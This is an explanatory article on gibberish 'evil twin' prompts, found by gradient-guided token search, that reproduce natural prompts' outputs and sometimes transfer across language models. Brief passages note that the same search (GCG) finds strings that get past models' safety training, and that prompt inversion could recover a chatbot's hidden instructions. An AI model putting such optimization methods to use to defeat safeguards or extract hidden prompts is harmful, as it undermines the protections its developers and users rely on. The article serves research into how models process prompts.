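# Gibberish prompts that reproduce the outputs of natural prompts and transfer across language models

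## Prompts, tokens and output distributions

A prompt is the text a language model receives, and the output is the text it produces in response. Most prompts are ordinary sentences, but an optimization program can also assemble unreadable strings, some of which make a model answer much as it answers a particular ordinary sentence. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for a substitute for "Describe the star formation process." on Vicuna-7b-v1.5, an openly available chat model, and found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", which includes three Cyrillic letters. They call such a string an "evil twin" of the original prompt, or a twin for short.

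Melamed and colleagues also tried a readable substitute. They showed GPT-4 a hundred replies that Vicuna had produced to the original request and asked it to guess the prompt. GPT-4 made a sensible guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?" They then scored both substitutes by KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The gibberish twin scored 4.4 and GPT-4's question scored 16.3, so the twin was the better substitute by this measure.

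### From a prompt to the probability of a reply

A tokenizer first splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Vicuna uses the tokenizer of Llama, Meta's family of models, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A search over tokens can put any piece next to any other, which produces strings like "bundcules" and "efect". The model represents each token as a list of numbers learned in training, called its embedding, and does all later computation on these numbers.

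Given a sequence of embeddings, the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probabilities cover only the next token, so to get a whole reply, a program picks a token according to them, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply ends.

The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product. Suppose that, after the star request, a model gives "Stars" a probability of 0.4 as the first token, then gives "form" 0.5, "in" 0.8 and "clouds" 0.25. The chance that its reply opens with those four tokens is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.04. In general, for a prompt p and a reply d with tokens d₁ to dₘ:

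P(d | p) = P(d₁ | p) × P(d₂ | p, d₁) × … × P(dₘ | p, d₁, …, dₘ₋₁)

Multiplying these factors gives long replies tiny probabilities (a hundred tokens at 0.5 each come to about 10⁻³⁰), so researchers usually add the logarithms of the factors instead.

The prompt p appears in every factor, so changing it can change the probability of every reply the model could give. The full set of those probabilities is the output distribution, and as far as the model's behavior goes, a prompt selects one such distribution. *Intriguing properties of language models*, a web page by George Washington University researchers, treats a prompt as "a distribution over possible answers". This is a slight simplification, because the same prompt selects a different distribution on each model. The difference matters a good deal when a prompt is moved from one model to another.

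Under this definition, two prompts are interchangeable for a model if they produce the same output distribution, whether or not a person can read them. Prompts that mean nearly the same thing to a person can produce very different distributions. For "Name two ways to aerate soil.", GPT-4's guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", scored 19.4, while the twin, "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", scored 3.7. GPT-4's version drops the request for two ways and adds a garden, so some of the gap comes from loose paraphrasing. Some of the apparent gibberish also has meaning, because "két" is Hungarian for "two" and keeps the number from the original prompt.

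The two KL figures in the star example measure how closely each substitute prompt reproduces the replies that one model gives to one original request. A model can answer GPT-4's question, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", just as informatively in different words, and the KL divergence will still be large. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) describes the example as a case in which several modern models are more likely to give information about star formation after the gibberish than after GPT-4's question, and concludes that researchers still fail to understand something fundamental about how models process language. That conclusion may well be right, but the KL figures support only a narrower claim about how closely one model's replies match.

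### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model is trained on a large body of text and continues whatever text it receives. Given the star request, it may write a second exam question as readily as an answer. Developers train some base models further on requests paired with suitable responses, which produces instruction-tuned models that treat the prompt as something to answer. Vicuna is instruction-tuned. The Pythia models, a research suite ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, are base models, and for these Melamed and colleagues used sentences from a text-completion dataset, not instructions, as the natural prompts.

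An instruction-tuned model receives the user's words inside a chat template, fixed text that marks where the request begins and where the answer should start. Melamed and colleagues kept this template in place, unchanged, during their searches, so the twin of the star request replaces only the request. The model still gets some of its cue to answer from the template. A twin on a Pythia model has no such template around it.

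### Hard prompts, soft prompts and gradients

Finding a twin by brute force is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token prompts. Researchers avoid this search in two ways, which produce different kinds of object.

One way to search for a prompt that reproduces another prompt's outputs is to use a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors fed to the model in place of token embeddings. The vectors need not match any token in the vocabulary, so the search can adjust every number smoothly. This worked well for Melamed and colleagues, who recovered soft prompts on a Pythia model and found that the KL divergence from the original prompt shrank as they supplied more sampled replies. But nobody can type a soft prompt into another model, and its vectors may be the wrong size. The smallest GPT-2 has embeddings of 768 numbers, while Llama's 7-billion-parameter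 model has embeddings of 4,096. Even where the sizes match, the same position in the vector stands for different things in different models. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes soft prompts as belonging to one model's latent space, whereas prompts made of real tokens are text, which all models share.

A hard prompt is a prompt made of real tokens, and all the twins are hard prompts. They are difficult to optimize because a token can only be replaced with another token, not adjusted slightly.

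Searches for hard prompts mostly deal with this by using gradients as a rough guide. The search starts from a loss, a number that is low when the prompt does what the researcher wants. The gradient gives, for each number in the prompt's embeddings, the rate at which the loss would change if that number moved slightly. For a soft prompt the search just follows the slope downhill. For a hard prompt, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used the slope to estimate the effect of a jump. If e is the embedding of the current token, e′ that of a possible replacement and ∇L the gradient of the loss at e, then

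estimated change in loss = (e′ − e) · ∇L

This takes one forward and one backward run of the model, after which all 32,000 replacements at a position can be scored with quick multiplications. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from e to e′, which is generally false because the embeddings of different tokens are far apart. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) therefore used the estimates to make a shortlist of the ten or hundred most promising tokens. They then ran the model on the prompt with each one swapped in and kept the best.

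All of this requires the model's weights, which the developers of closed models do not release. The resulting prompts look like gibberish because the loss measures only how the model responds to them and does not reward correct spelling or grammar.

### Three goals for an optimized prompt

The loss can express quite different wishes, and the research on gibberish prompts mixes three of them.

Finding a twin is the most demanding goal, because the twin must reproduce the natural prompt's whole output distribution, including replies that the model gives only occasionally. The search samples replies to the natural prompt and looks for another prompt that makes all of those replies as probable as possible.

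Other researchers have searched for text that forces one fixed output. Wallace and colleagues looked for a few words that would push a classifier toward a chosen answer on any input. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews made one model label most of them negative, cutting its accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Rakotonirina and colleagues looked for ten-token prompts that would make a model produce one exact continuation when it always chose the most probable next token. One of their prompts for the continuation "parents are going through a divorce." is "###iotics parental = depressive teen ? lossJulies".

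The remaining goal is a high score on a task. The optimized words accompany an input, such as a film review, and the search keeps the words that lead to the most correct answers. Shin and colleagues found that RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, classified reviews best when the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" followed each review. It classified 91.4% of the test set correctly, compared with 85.2% with a prompt written by hand. Deng and colleagues obtained the prompt "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either" for changing the sentiment of sentences.

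Evidence about one of these goals does not carry over to the others. A twin with a KL divergence of zero would also meet the other two, since identical distributions give identical most probable replies and task scores. The star twin's divergence is 4.4, so even that inference is only approximate. Matching replies or task scores do not show that the distributions match. Two prompts can share a most probable continuation even if one gives it a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.05, and all the other probabilities differ. A task score constrains the distribution even less. In Shin and colleagues' sentiment test, the model counted as having judged a review positive if words such as "marvelous" and "philanthrop" together outweighed a similar list of negative ones, and the tens of thousands of other probabilities did not affect the result.

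The term "evil twins" does not always imply a matching output distribution. Rakotonirina and colleagues use it for their ten-token prompts, although they required a match on only a single continuation. The same caution applies to transfer, which means trying a prompt on a target model after optimizing it on a source model. A prompt can keep its task score on the target while the target's replies look nothing like the source's.

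### How the work developed, and why transfer seemed surprising

This line of work began with attacks. In 2019 Wallace and colleagues published their adversarial triggers, building on an earlier technique for flipping single characters or words. In 2020 Shin and colleagues used the same gradient search to draw out what a model already knew. In 2022 Deng and colleagues replaced the gradient search with a small network that proposed prompts and was rewarded for the results. Rakotonirina and colleagues remark that readable prompts then became good enough to make the original purpose, replacing handwritten prompts, somewhat obsolete. Attention went back to attacks, and in 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that changes one token at a time, to find strings that get past a model's safety training. Melamed and colleagues used GCG for a harmless purpose,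 finding strings that reproduce the output distribution of an ordinary prompt. They first posted their paper in November 2023 and published it a year later at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing.

They also ran their twins on models other than the one they had searched on, and many still worked, which they call remarkable. Deng and colleagues had already called it surprising that their own gibberish kept much of its effect on other models. A request in plain English works on many models because they all learned English, largely from overlapping text. No model learned to respond to "bundcules" that way, because nobody writes it. The search chose each token in a twin using the gradients and probabilities of one particular model, and Shin and colleagues had described their method as building prompts "customized" to the model in hand. It was therefore natural to expect such a string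 to exploit quirks in one model's weights and fail on others.

Early evidence pointed against that expectation. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues found a trigger on the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 that also worked on the 345-million-parameter version. Transfer has remained unreliable, however. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts optimized for chess puzzles on one current model improved results on another in 31 of 49 pairings and worsened them in 16.

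Deng and colleagues concluded from transfer that separately trained models have "grasped shared structures for prompting". If that is right, and if the structures are unrelated to what the words mean to people, then models share a way of responding to text that human readers cannot see. But the star twin contains the words "of stars", and the soil twin contains "aerate soil" and a Hungarian numeral. Those fragments could make the prompts work on other models through their ordinary meaning. Whether transfer is evidence of anything stranger depends on how closely the twins match their originals, which of their tokens produce the effect, and how much of the effect on other models remains once the readable pieces are accounted for.

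## Finding a gibberish prompt that reproduces a natural one

The search for a twin starts from the replies to the natural prompt and never uses the prompt's wording. *PROPANE* (Melamed, Kim and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the evil-twins paper, framed the task as an inverse problem: given replies from an unknown prompt, find a prompt that would have produced them. One proposed use was reconstructing a chatbot's hidden instructions from transcripts of its conversations. The search needs the replies, a way to compute how probable each reply is under a candidate prompt, and a procedure for proposing better candidates.

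### From sampled replies to a loss

Write p\* for the natural prompt and p for a candidate. The KL divergence between them is

d(p\* ‖ p) = E[ log P(d | p\*) − log P(d | p) ]

where d is a reply and E is the average over the replies the model gives to p\*. The bracket compares how probable a reply is under the two prompts. The logarithms are natural ones, so the unit is the nat.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, because the number of possible replies is astronomically large. But it is easy to sample replies d₁ to dₙ from the model's answers to p\* and average over those:

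estimated d(p\* ‖ p) = (1/n) Σ [ log P(dᵢ | p\*) − log P(dᵢ | p) ]

Melamed and colleagues used 100 replies per prompt. As a smaller example, if three replies have log probabilities of −50, −61 and −40 under the natural prompt and −52.9, −67 and −44 under a candidate, the differences are 2.9, 6 and 4, and the estimate is their average, 4.3 nats.

The natural prompt's own average, −50.3 in this example, is the same whichever candidate the search is considering. Dropping it changes every candidate's score by the same amount and leaves their ranking alone. What remains is the loss

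L(p) = −(1/n) Σ log P(dᵢ | p)

and the candidate with the lowest loss is the one under which the sampled replies are most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. The search can therefore run without knowing p\* at all, and Melamed and colleagues need the original prompt only at the end, to turn the loss back into a KL divergence.

The natural prompt itself is the best possible solution, with a divergence of zero. In a comparison on 100 prompts, it beat the result of every search method at least 99% of the time. Twins are gibberish because most of the enormous space of token sequences is unreadable and the search stops at one that fits the replies fairly well, not because gibberish fits them better than English does.

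The divergence is averaged over the original prompt's replies, so it penalizes a candidate heavily for making one of those replies improbable, and much less for producing replies the original would never give. A prompt that behaved exactly like the original half the time and produced nonsense the other half would have a divergence of only log 2, or about 0.7.

### What a score of 4.3 means

For the request "Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI.", the warm-started twin that Melamed and colleagues found on Vicuna scored 4.3. GPT-4's readable guess, "What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI?", scored 14.0. The score is an average of log ratios, so raising e to the score gives the geometric average of the ratios. On that average, a reply sampled from the original prompt is about 74 times less likely under the twin and about 1.2 million times less likely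 under GPT-4's question.

Those factors are less extreme than they look because they apply to whole replies, which have tiny probabilities. A factor per token would be easier to judge, but it depends on the length of the replies, which Melamed and colleagues do not report. If the replies ran to 100 tokens, the twin's 4.3 nats would come to 0.043 per token, making each token on average about 4% less likely than under the original, compared with 13% for GPT-4's question. At 20 tokens, the figures would be 19% and 50%. The loss is probably not spread evenly across tokens. If a prompt makes the model open with a numbered list instead of a sentence, most of the loss comes from the first few tokens.

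Some plain English pairs in the results help explain the scale. "Calculate 7 multiplied by 5." scored 4.7 as a substitute for "Calculate 7 times 5.", slightly worse than the gibberish twin of the AI request. "What was the major cause of the ice age?" scored 2.2 as a substitute for the same question with "is". A score around 4 is thus about what a close paraphrase can get, at least for a simple request.

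Melamed and colleagues say they chose KL divergence partly because it bounds a more intuitive quantity, the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two prompts give to the same event, such as "the reply mentions unemployment", and it ranges from 0 to 1. By Pinsker's inequality, the distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. For a score of 4.3, this bound is about 1.47, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1. The bound is informative only for scores below 2.

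A sharper inequality would not help much, because two very different kinds of prompt can score 4.3. One kind gives exactly the original's distribution of replies one time in 74 and something unrelated the rest of the time. Its KL divergence would be log 74, which is 4.3, and its total variation distance would be almost 1. A prompt that always gives the right kind of answer in slightly different words could also score 4.3. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024) write in the abstract of the published version that twins "provably elicit similar behavior", but "provably" is therefore too strong for most of them.

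The replies are more informative than the inequality. For "Suggest an interesting book to read.", Melamed and colleagues print samples from Vicuna. Replies to the original prompt mentioned *Sapiens* and *The Alchemist*, and both replies shown for its gibberish twin, which scored 2.5, also recommended *The Alchemist*. GPT-4's guess at the prompt, which asked for an inspiring book about starting a business, scored 27.4, and Vicuna recommended *The Lean Startup*. The researchers picked only a few samples for a figure, but the samples suggest that a low score means the two prompts produce similar replies.

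It is also unclear whether the optimizer had already seen the replies used to score the hard prompts. Melamed and colleagues measured the divergence for soft prompts on 100 held-out replies, but they mention no held-out set for hard prompts. If the search and the scoring used the same 100 replies, the twins' scores are somewhat too favorable, because the search would have partly fitted accidents of that sample. GPT-4 also saw the replies, but nobody adjusted its guesses token by token to fit them, so the bias would favor the twins. A short prompt can fit the accidents of 100 replies only to a limited extent, so a gap as wide as the one between 4.3 and 14.0 would probably remain on a fresh sample, though smaller differences might not.

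### Greedy Coordinate Gradient, step by step

The loss measures how good a candidate prompt is. To find candidates, Melamed and colleagues use GCG, which starts from some prompt with a fixed number of tokens and repeats four steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every position of the current prompt. GCG treats each position as a row of 32,000 switches, one for each token in the vocabulary, with the current token's switch on. The gradient then contains one number per switch, which estimates how the loss would respond to that token.
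2. At each position, list the k tokens with the most promising gradients.
3. Draw replacements at random from these lists. Each draw gives a candidate that differs from the current prompt in one token.
4. Run the model on the candidates to get their true losses, and make the one with the lowest loss the new current prompt.

The first step scores each token v by e_v · ∇L, the dot product of its embedding and the gradient at the position. AutoPrompt also subtracts e · ∇L for the current token, but this term is the same for every replacement at a given position, so it does not change the shortlist. AutoPrompt works on one position at a time, while GCG compares candidates from all positions.

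The fourth step takes a lot of compute for a twin because the loss for each candidate covers all 100 sampled replies. An attack typically targets only one short opening phrase.

GCG can swap tokens but cannot insert or delete them, which affects many of the results. The best improvement to "Calculate 7 multiplied by 5." would be the original request, "Calculate 7 times 5.", but that has fewer tokens, so no series of swaps leads to it. Three runs starting from "Calculate 7 multiplied by 5." all returned it unchanged, with its score of 4.7. Melamed and colleagues describe GCG as "rather unstable" and suggest that future methods should change several tokens at once and let the length vary.

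### Cold starts, warm starts and GPT-4's guesses

The search can start from arbitrary tokens (a cold start) or from a readable guess at the original prompt (a warm start). To compare the two, Melamed and colleagues drew 100 requests at random from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions for training chat models, and sampled 100 Vicuna replies to each. For each request, they gave the replies to GPT-4, asked for five different short prompts that could have produced them, and picked one at random. They used that guess both as the warm start and as a baseline.

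Each cell gives the share of the 100 requests on which the row's method came closer to the original than the column's method. A tie counts as half for each method.

| Method | Beats GPT-4's guess | Beats cold start | Beats warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's guess | – | 46% | 8.5% |
| GCG, cold start | 54% | – | 10% |
| GCG, warm start | 92% | 90% | – |
| Warm start with fluency penalty | 90% | 88% | 53% |
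| Warm start with pruned vocabulary | 94% | 92% | 56% |
| Soft prompt | 99% | 100% | 94% |

GCG from a cold start works about as well as asking GPT-4. On 100 requests, 54 wins are well within chance, and Melamed and colleagues call the two methods roughly on par. For the AI request, the cold-started twin scored 14.3 and GPT-4 scored 14.0.

The warm start's search begins at GPT-4's guess and keeps swaps that lower the loss, so one helpful swap is enough for a win. The size of the gains is therefore better evidence than the 92% win rate. The AI request went from 14.0 to 4.3, and a request for a customer-service reply about a wrong item went from 8.6 to 0.9.

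GPT-4 could also have been a stronger competitor. Melamed and colleagues picked one of its five guesses at random, but anyone with access to the model can score all five and keep the best. They drew a new guess for each variant of the method, so the results include three of GPT-4's guesses for the star request from the opening example. "What leads to the creation of new stars?" scored 16.3, "Describe the process by which a star is formed." scored 13.2, and "What is the star formation process?" scored 0.7, where lower is better. The last is ordinary English and a much better substitute than the gibberish twin, which scored 4.4. In this experiment, gibberish beats GPT-4's typical readable paraphrase, but it would probably win less often against the best of five.

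GPT-4's bad guesses tend to be too specific. For "Generate two new features which the IoT device can provide." (an IoT device is one connected to the internet), one guess added that the features should improve medical treatments, and another that they should enhance a smart farm. These guesses scored 29.6 and 23.7. For "Invent a computer gaming character that uses magic.", one guess named the character Luna and another named it Phoenix Blackwood. GPT-4 presumably saw these details in particular replies and assumed the prompt had asked for them.

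### What a warm-started twin keeps

Many twins contain words from the original prompt, partly because of the warm start. GPT-4 can infer the topic from the replies, so its guess already contains most of the important words. Replacing one of those words usually increases the loss, so the search tends to keep them. The twin of the customer-service request begins with "Write a customer service responseutions" and contains "received the wrong item". It is one of the closest matches in the results and one of the most readable.

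The twin of the AI request shows the same thing less neatly. The words "caused", "use" and "AI" from GPT-4's question all remain in "problem которы vil causedə To use zou AI". The twin also ends with its subject, "AI", which fits the finding by Rakotonirina and colleagues that the last token of a machine-made prompt is often readable and strongly affects the output. But the search replaced GPT-4's "issues" with "problem", which is closer to the original request's "problems", even though it had access only to the replies.

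In another case, GPT-4's guess for "Give 5 examples of common family values." was "Can you share examples of widely accepted family values?", which scored 9.0. The twin contains "Five examples ofecommon family values" and scored 2.2. The guess had left out the number and the word "common", and the search restored both. In cases like these, the optimized prompt looks less like English than the guess but is closer in meaning to the original.

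The same examples suggest where some of the gibberish comes from. GCG cannot delete a token, so when the starting guess contains unneeded words, it can only replace them with something harmless. GPT-4's guess about the smart farm began with "Describe two new features that an IoT device can provide", which is nearly the original request, and then added the farm. After the search, the first part was still legible as "Think two new features that that IoT device can provide", but the farm had become a string of unrelated fragments. The score fell from 23.7 to 1.4. In another example, Phoenix Blackwood became "Krist innov tutorialswood", and the score fell from 27.3 to 4.4. Replacing unneeded words in this way would explain how a prompt can become much less readable and much more accurate in the same run. Melamed and colleagues do not make this argument, and a proper test would delete the fragments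 and see whether the replies change.

Cold starts show more clearly what the search finds by itself, because arbitrary tokens pass on no meaning. The results are still full of recognizable words, often in several languages. For "Calculate 7 times 5." the search found a string containing "Seven", "times" and "fünf" (German for "five"). For "When were atomic weapons first used?" it found one containing "Cuando" (Spanish for "when"), "nuclear" and "использова" (the stem of the Russian verb for "use"), which in that order are a fair summary of the question. The scores were 8.8 and 7.5, so neither string is a close match.

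The cold start sometimes does better than the warm start. GPT-4's guesses for "Write a review for a book of your choice." all named a particular book and scored about 26. The cold start ended at 3.6 with a string that contains little besides "book" and "review", slightly better than the warm start's 3.8. For "Suggest a creative idea for a marketing campaign." the cold start scored 5.9 and the warm start 10.0. Both requests are so general that a couple of topic words nearly determine the replies, and the warm start has to remove a lot of misleading detail.

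### Making the prompts more readable

If readable words help, it seems natural to push the search toward readable prompts. Melamed and colleagues tried this in two ways.

The fluency penalty adds a term to the loss for prompts that the model itself finds improbable as text:

L(p) = −(1/n) Σ log P(dᵢ | p) − γ log P(p)

Here P(p) is the probability the model gives to the prompt as a piece of writing, and γ sets how much that counts. (The formula in *PROPANE* has a plus sign before γ, which would reward improbable prompts. The accompanying text makes clear that this is a slip.)

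Vocabulary pruning limits the tokens the search can use. Melamed and colleagues ran Vicuna's tokenizer over an English corpus and blocked every token that never appeared, about 15,000 of the 32,000 in its vocabulary. This removes the Cyrillic and most of the odd symbols, but the search can still combine English word fragments in any order.

As the table shows, neither change made much difference to the match, and in 2023 the researchers found no statistically significant improvement from either. Comparisons between the variants are also noisy because each variant started from its own GPT-4 guess. On the atomic weapons question, those guesses scored 28.3, 6.3 and 12.3 before any search, and the twins ended in the same order, at 4.4, 0.7 and 2.4. Some of the apparent difference between methods probably comes from chance variation in the starting guesses.

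Both variants produced prompts with fewer special characters, but they were still not English. The fluency variant's twin for the atomic weapons question was "createdhöokercussionгда when atomic weapons född used".

In a later version of the paper, Melamed and colleagues tested the penalty with γ at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 1.0, running 50 rounds of search each time on Vicuna from warm starts and on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from cold starts. They found a trade-off, which they call "perhaps surprising": the more natural the prompt, the worse it matched. Even at 0.05, the value they used for their examples, the penalty made the match worse. This is surprising because the original request is natural and matches perfectly, so the trade-off must come from the search and not from the task itself. There may be no path of single swaps from a readable guess to the original request along which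 every step is both good English and an improvement, and the penalty keeps the search from passing through gibberish that would otherwise lower the loss.

### Where the search fails

On some prompts, no version of the method found a close match. For "I started eating healthier.", GPT-4's guesses scored 41.8 and 44.1. The searches lowered the score to 23.9 with a warm start, 23.8 with a cold start, 26.7 with the fluency penalty and 17.7 with the pruned vocabulary. At a score of 23.9, a typical reply to the original is still about 24 billion times less likely under the twin.

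That prompt is a remark, but GPT-4 misread it as the instruction "Explain how you made improvements to your eating habits." The warm-started twin kept most of those words, so it probably carried over the misreading. The cold-started twin recovered the word "began" on its own but did no better. Another plain statement, "The students are excited about their upcoming assignment.", was also hard to reproduce, with a score of 12.4 from a warm start and 32.7 from a cold one.

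Prompts that contain specific material also cause failures. One prompt asked for a query on a database table with named columns, and the four searches ended between 17.4 and 23.7. The replies presumably repeat the names of the table and its columns, and a prompt that leaves those names out makes every repetition improbable. The clearest case is a request to explain the saying "I see not the waves but the hand of God". GPT-4 copied the saying into its guess and scored 1.2, which the warm-started search could not improve. The cold-started search scored 36.8. It would have had to assemble the exact quotation one token at a time, and getting half of it right would have improved the score little.

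### How much the restriction to real tokens costs

The soft-prompt row in the table gives a rough idea of what the search loses by working with real tokens. Melamed and colleagues minimized the same loss by gradient descent, starting from random vectors Z and repeating

Z ← Z − η ∇L(Z)

where η is the step size. On the same 100 requests the result came closer to the original than the warm-started twin 94% of the time.

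In a soft-prompt test on Pythia, the divergence on held-out replies fell toward zero as the optimizer received more samples. This supports the objective, because it shows that the sampled replies contain enough information to recover the prompt's behavior. But the test covered only one prompt on the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and the reported results come from the best of 200 rounds, so the divergence looks a little lower than it would in a single unselected run.

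Finding a good soft prompt and then replacing each vector with the nearest real token is unlikely to work well. Melamed and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bailey and colleagues, who found that soft prompts lie outside the region where the embeddings of real tokens are. The nearest token may therefore be far from the vector it replaces, and the model may respond to it quite differently.

### Other models

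All the scores so far come from Vicuna. To test whether the method works on other models, Melamed and colleagues ran 100 rounds of warm-started search on Microsoft's Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), Mistral's instruction-tuned model (7 billion) and Google's Gemma (2 billion). They used 100 coding requests from OpenHermes-2.5, another collection of instructions, as the natural prompts. They plotted each prompt's score before and after the search and describe the results as similar to those on the other model families.

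The matches on the Pythia base models were much looser. The natural prompts were 100 sentences to continue, and the average twin scored 13.3 on the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, and 21.0 on the one with 2.8 billion. Each score was measured on the same model used for the search. Even at 13.3, a typical continuation is about 590,000 times less likely under the twin than under the original prompt, so the word "twin" overstates how well many of these prompts match. The Pythia and Vicuna experiments differ in model, prompts and kind of output, so it is hard to say why the Pythia matches were looser.

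Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) built the largest collection of twins in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*. They applied the same objective and GCG to 17 open models with between 135 million and 3 billion parameters, and stopped at 3 billion because the search takes so much computing power. For each model they took 1,200 natural prompts, 300 each from three instruction datasets (Alpaca, OpenHermes-2.5 and Dolly) and from WikiText, which contains passages from Wikipedia. Each search ran for up to 500 steps and stopped early if the score reached 5 or less. They then discarded every prompt whose final score was above 10. The table shows how many of the 1,200 were left.

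| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 1,156 | 1,068 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 891 | 765 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 638 | 624 |
| Pythia, 1.4B | 1,121 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 671 | 1,081 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 532 | 1,079 |
| SmolLM2, 135M | 1,144 | 1,079 |
| SmolLM2, 360M | 1,073 | 1,118 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 887 | 682 |

About 77% of the searches passed, with rates ranging from 96% on the Gemma base model to 44% on the larger Qwen base model. The biggest model was the hardest in the Llama and SmolLM2 families and nearly the hardest in the Pythia family. Instruction tuning had no consistent effect. It raised the pass rate a great deal on Qwen but lowered it on Llama.

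These counts depend on fairly lenient thresholds. A score of 10 means that a typical reply is about 22,000 times less likely under the substitute than under the original, and Pinsker's bound gives no information at either 5 or 10. On Vicuna, some of GPT-4's readable guesses would have passed the same filter without any search. The study also does not show how close the twins could have come, because the search stopped at 5. A search that reached 5 after 80 steps left the other 420 unused.

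Melamed and colleagues also trained a small model of their own on simple children's stories, with a tokenizer whose 46,137 tokens are mostly whole words. The search therefore cannot build strings like "bundcules", and every twin is a list of dictionary words and names. Of 5,000 prompts, 2,043 (41%) passed the filter, the lowest rate in the study. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." one twin begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat Jazz Tom". It has 20 tokens, compared with 11 in the original sentence, and apart from "Tom" almost nothing in it has a visible connection to that sentence.

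The filter also means that patterns in the surviving twins, whether in their tokens or in how the models process them, may not hold for gibberish prompts in general, because they come only from prompts on which the search succeeded. For the larger Qwen base model, the search succeeded on fewer than half of the original prompts. The prompts that dropped out may well be those whose behavior is hardest to reproduce with a few suggestive words, like the remark about eating healthier.

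## Which tokens in a gibberish prompt do the work

The soil twin, "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", appears to contain a few useful words surrounded by nonsense. Melamed and colleagues tested in their 2024 paper whether the useful words alone produce the replies, and found that nearly every token seemed to matter. Rakotonirina and colleagues then deleted and swapped tokens in a different set of gibberish prompts and found many that had very little effect. Which tokens matter also affects how to explain transfer, because if a few ordinary words produce the effect, it is not very surprising that the prompt works on another model that has learned the same words.

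### Swapping in the unknown token

Melamed and colleagues replaced one token at a time with the unknown token, a placeholder that tokenizers reserve for text they cannot represent. They did this at each of the first six positions of 100 natural prompts and of their twins, on several models, and measured

d(p ‖ rᵢ(p))

where p is the intact prompt and rᵢ(p) is the same prompt with position i replaced. If the odd-looking tokens were idle, many of these replacements would score zero. On Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2, very few replacements in the twins did. Replacing a token also generally cost more in a twin than in a natural prompt. Melamed and colleagues concluded that twins depend on all their tokens being present in a way that natural prompts do not.

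The measure compares a damaged prompt with its own intact version, so a high score means that the twin's behavior changed, but the twin may not have moved further from the natural prompt it imitates. The test also covers only the first six positions, so it leaves out the end of any longer prompt, which later turned out to be the most important part.

### Deleting tokens

The ten-token prompts of Rakotonirina and colleagues meet an easier requirement than a twin does, since each only has to determine the model's most probable continuation. On Pythia-1.4B, that continuation averaged about nine tokens. The revised version of their paper (2025) focuses on 208 such prompts for Pythia-6.9B.

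They pruned each ten-token prompt greedily, deleting one token at a time until any further deletion would change the continuation. This shortened 73.2% of the prompts, by 2.6 tokens on average, so most of the tokens had to stay.

They then pruned the Wikipedia sentences that the continuations came from. More than 99.5% of these had at least one removable token, and on average 23.8 of their 39 tokens could be removed. Longer text has more removable tokens, but the difference remains when counting only the last ten tokens of each sentence, as the table shows.

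| Model | Gibberish prompts tested | Gibberish prompts with a dispensable token | Natural prompts with a dispensable token among the last ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4B | 2,473 | 60% | 95% |
| Pythia, 6.9B | 208 | 73% | 95% |
| Pythia, 12B | 129 | 86% | 99% |
| OLMo, 1B | 500 | 60% | 97% |
| OLMo, 7B | 115 | 60% | 98% |
| OLMo, 7B, instruction-tuned | 104 | 27% | 90% |

OLMo is a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. On every model, natural text contained more dispensable tokens than gibberish did. This agrees with Melamed and colleagues' comparison, so the two groups disagree only about whether gibberish has any dispensable tokens.

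A token's strange appearance is a poor guide to whether the prompt needs it. In the first version of their paper, Rakotonirina and colleagues found that on Pythia-1.4B, 32.9% of the deleted tokens were digits, punctuation, code fragments or non-ASCII characters, compared with 24.5% of the tokens that had to stay. So about two thirds of the deleted tokens looked like language. The tokens that stayed were typically content words such as "filmmaker", "soundtrack" and "represents", while the deleted ones were typically "also", "they", "well" and single letters.

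They also tested whether deletable tokens have little effect in other prompts, by inserting three of them at random places in natural prompts. They compared the continuations before and after the insertion using BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share and is 1 for identical texts. The average was 0.40, compared with 0.37 for three tokens that had never been deletable. The difference is statistically reliable but tiny, so whether a token can be deleted seems to depend mostly on the prompt around it.

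Rakotonirina and colleagues think deletable tokens are there because the search fixes the prompt's length in advance and has to fill every slot. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, attribute gibberish in general to searches that score prompts only by how probable they make the answer, not by how probable the prompts are as text. Their method samples prompts according to both, and it can insert and delete tokens as well as replace them, so the prompt's length can change. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model tuned to answer factual questions, it produced much more readable prompts, but these made the answers slightly less probable than the real questions did.

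That does not settle why the idle tokens appear. The sampler also started from a readable question that a second model had generated from the answer, so several things changed at once. When Nando Tezoh and colleagues added the same readability term to GCG and started it from random tokens, the prompts were still far less fluent than real questions. The missing term is therefore only part of the explanation, which is consistent with the fluency penalty's results on Vicuna.

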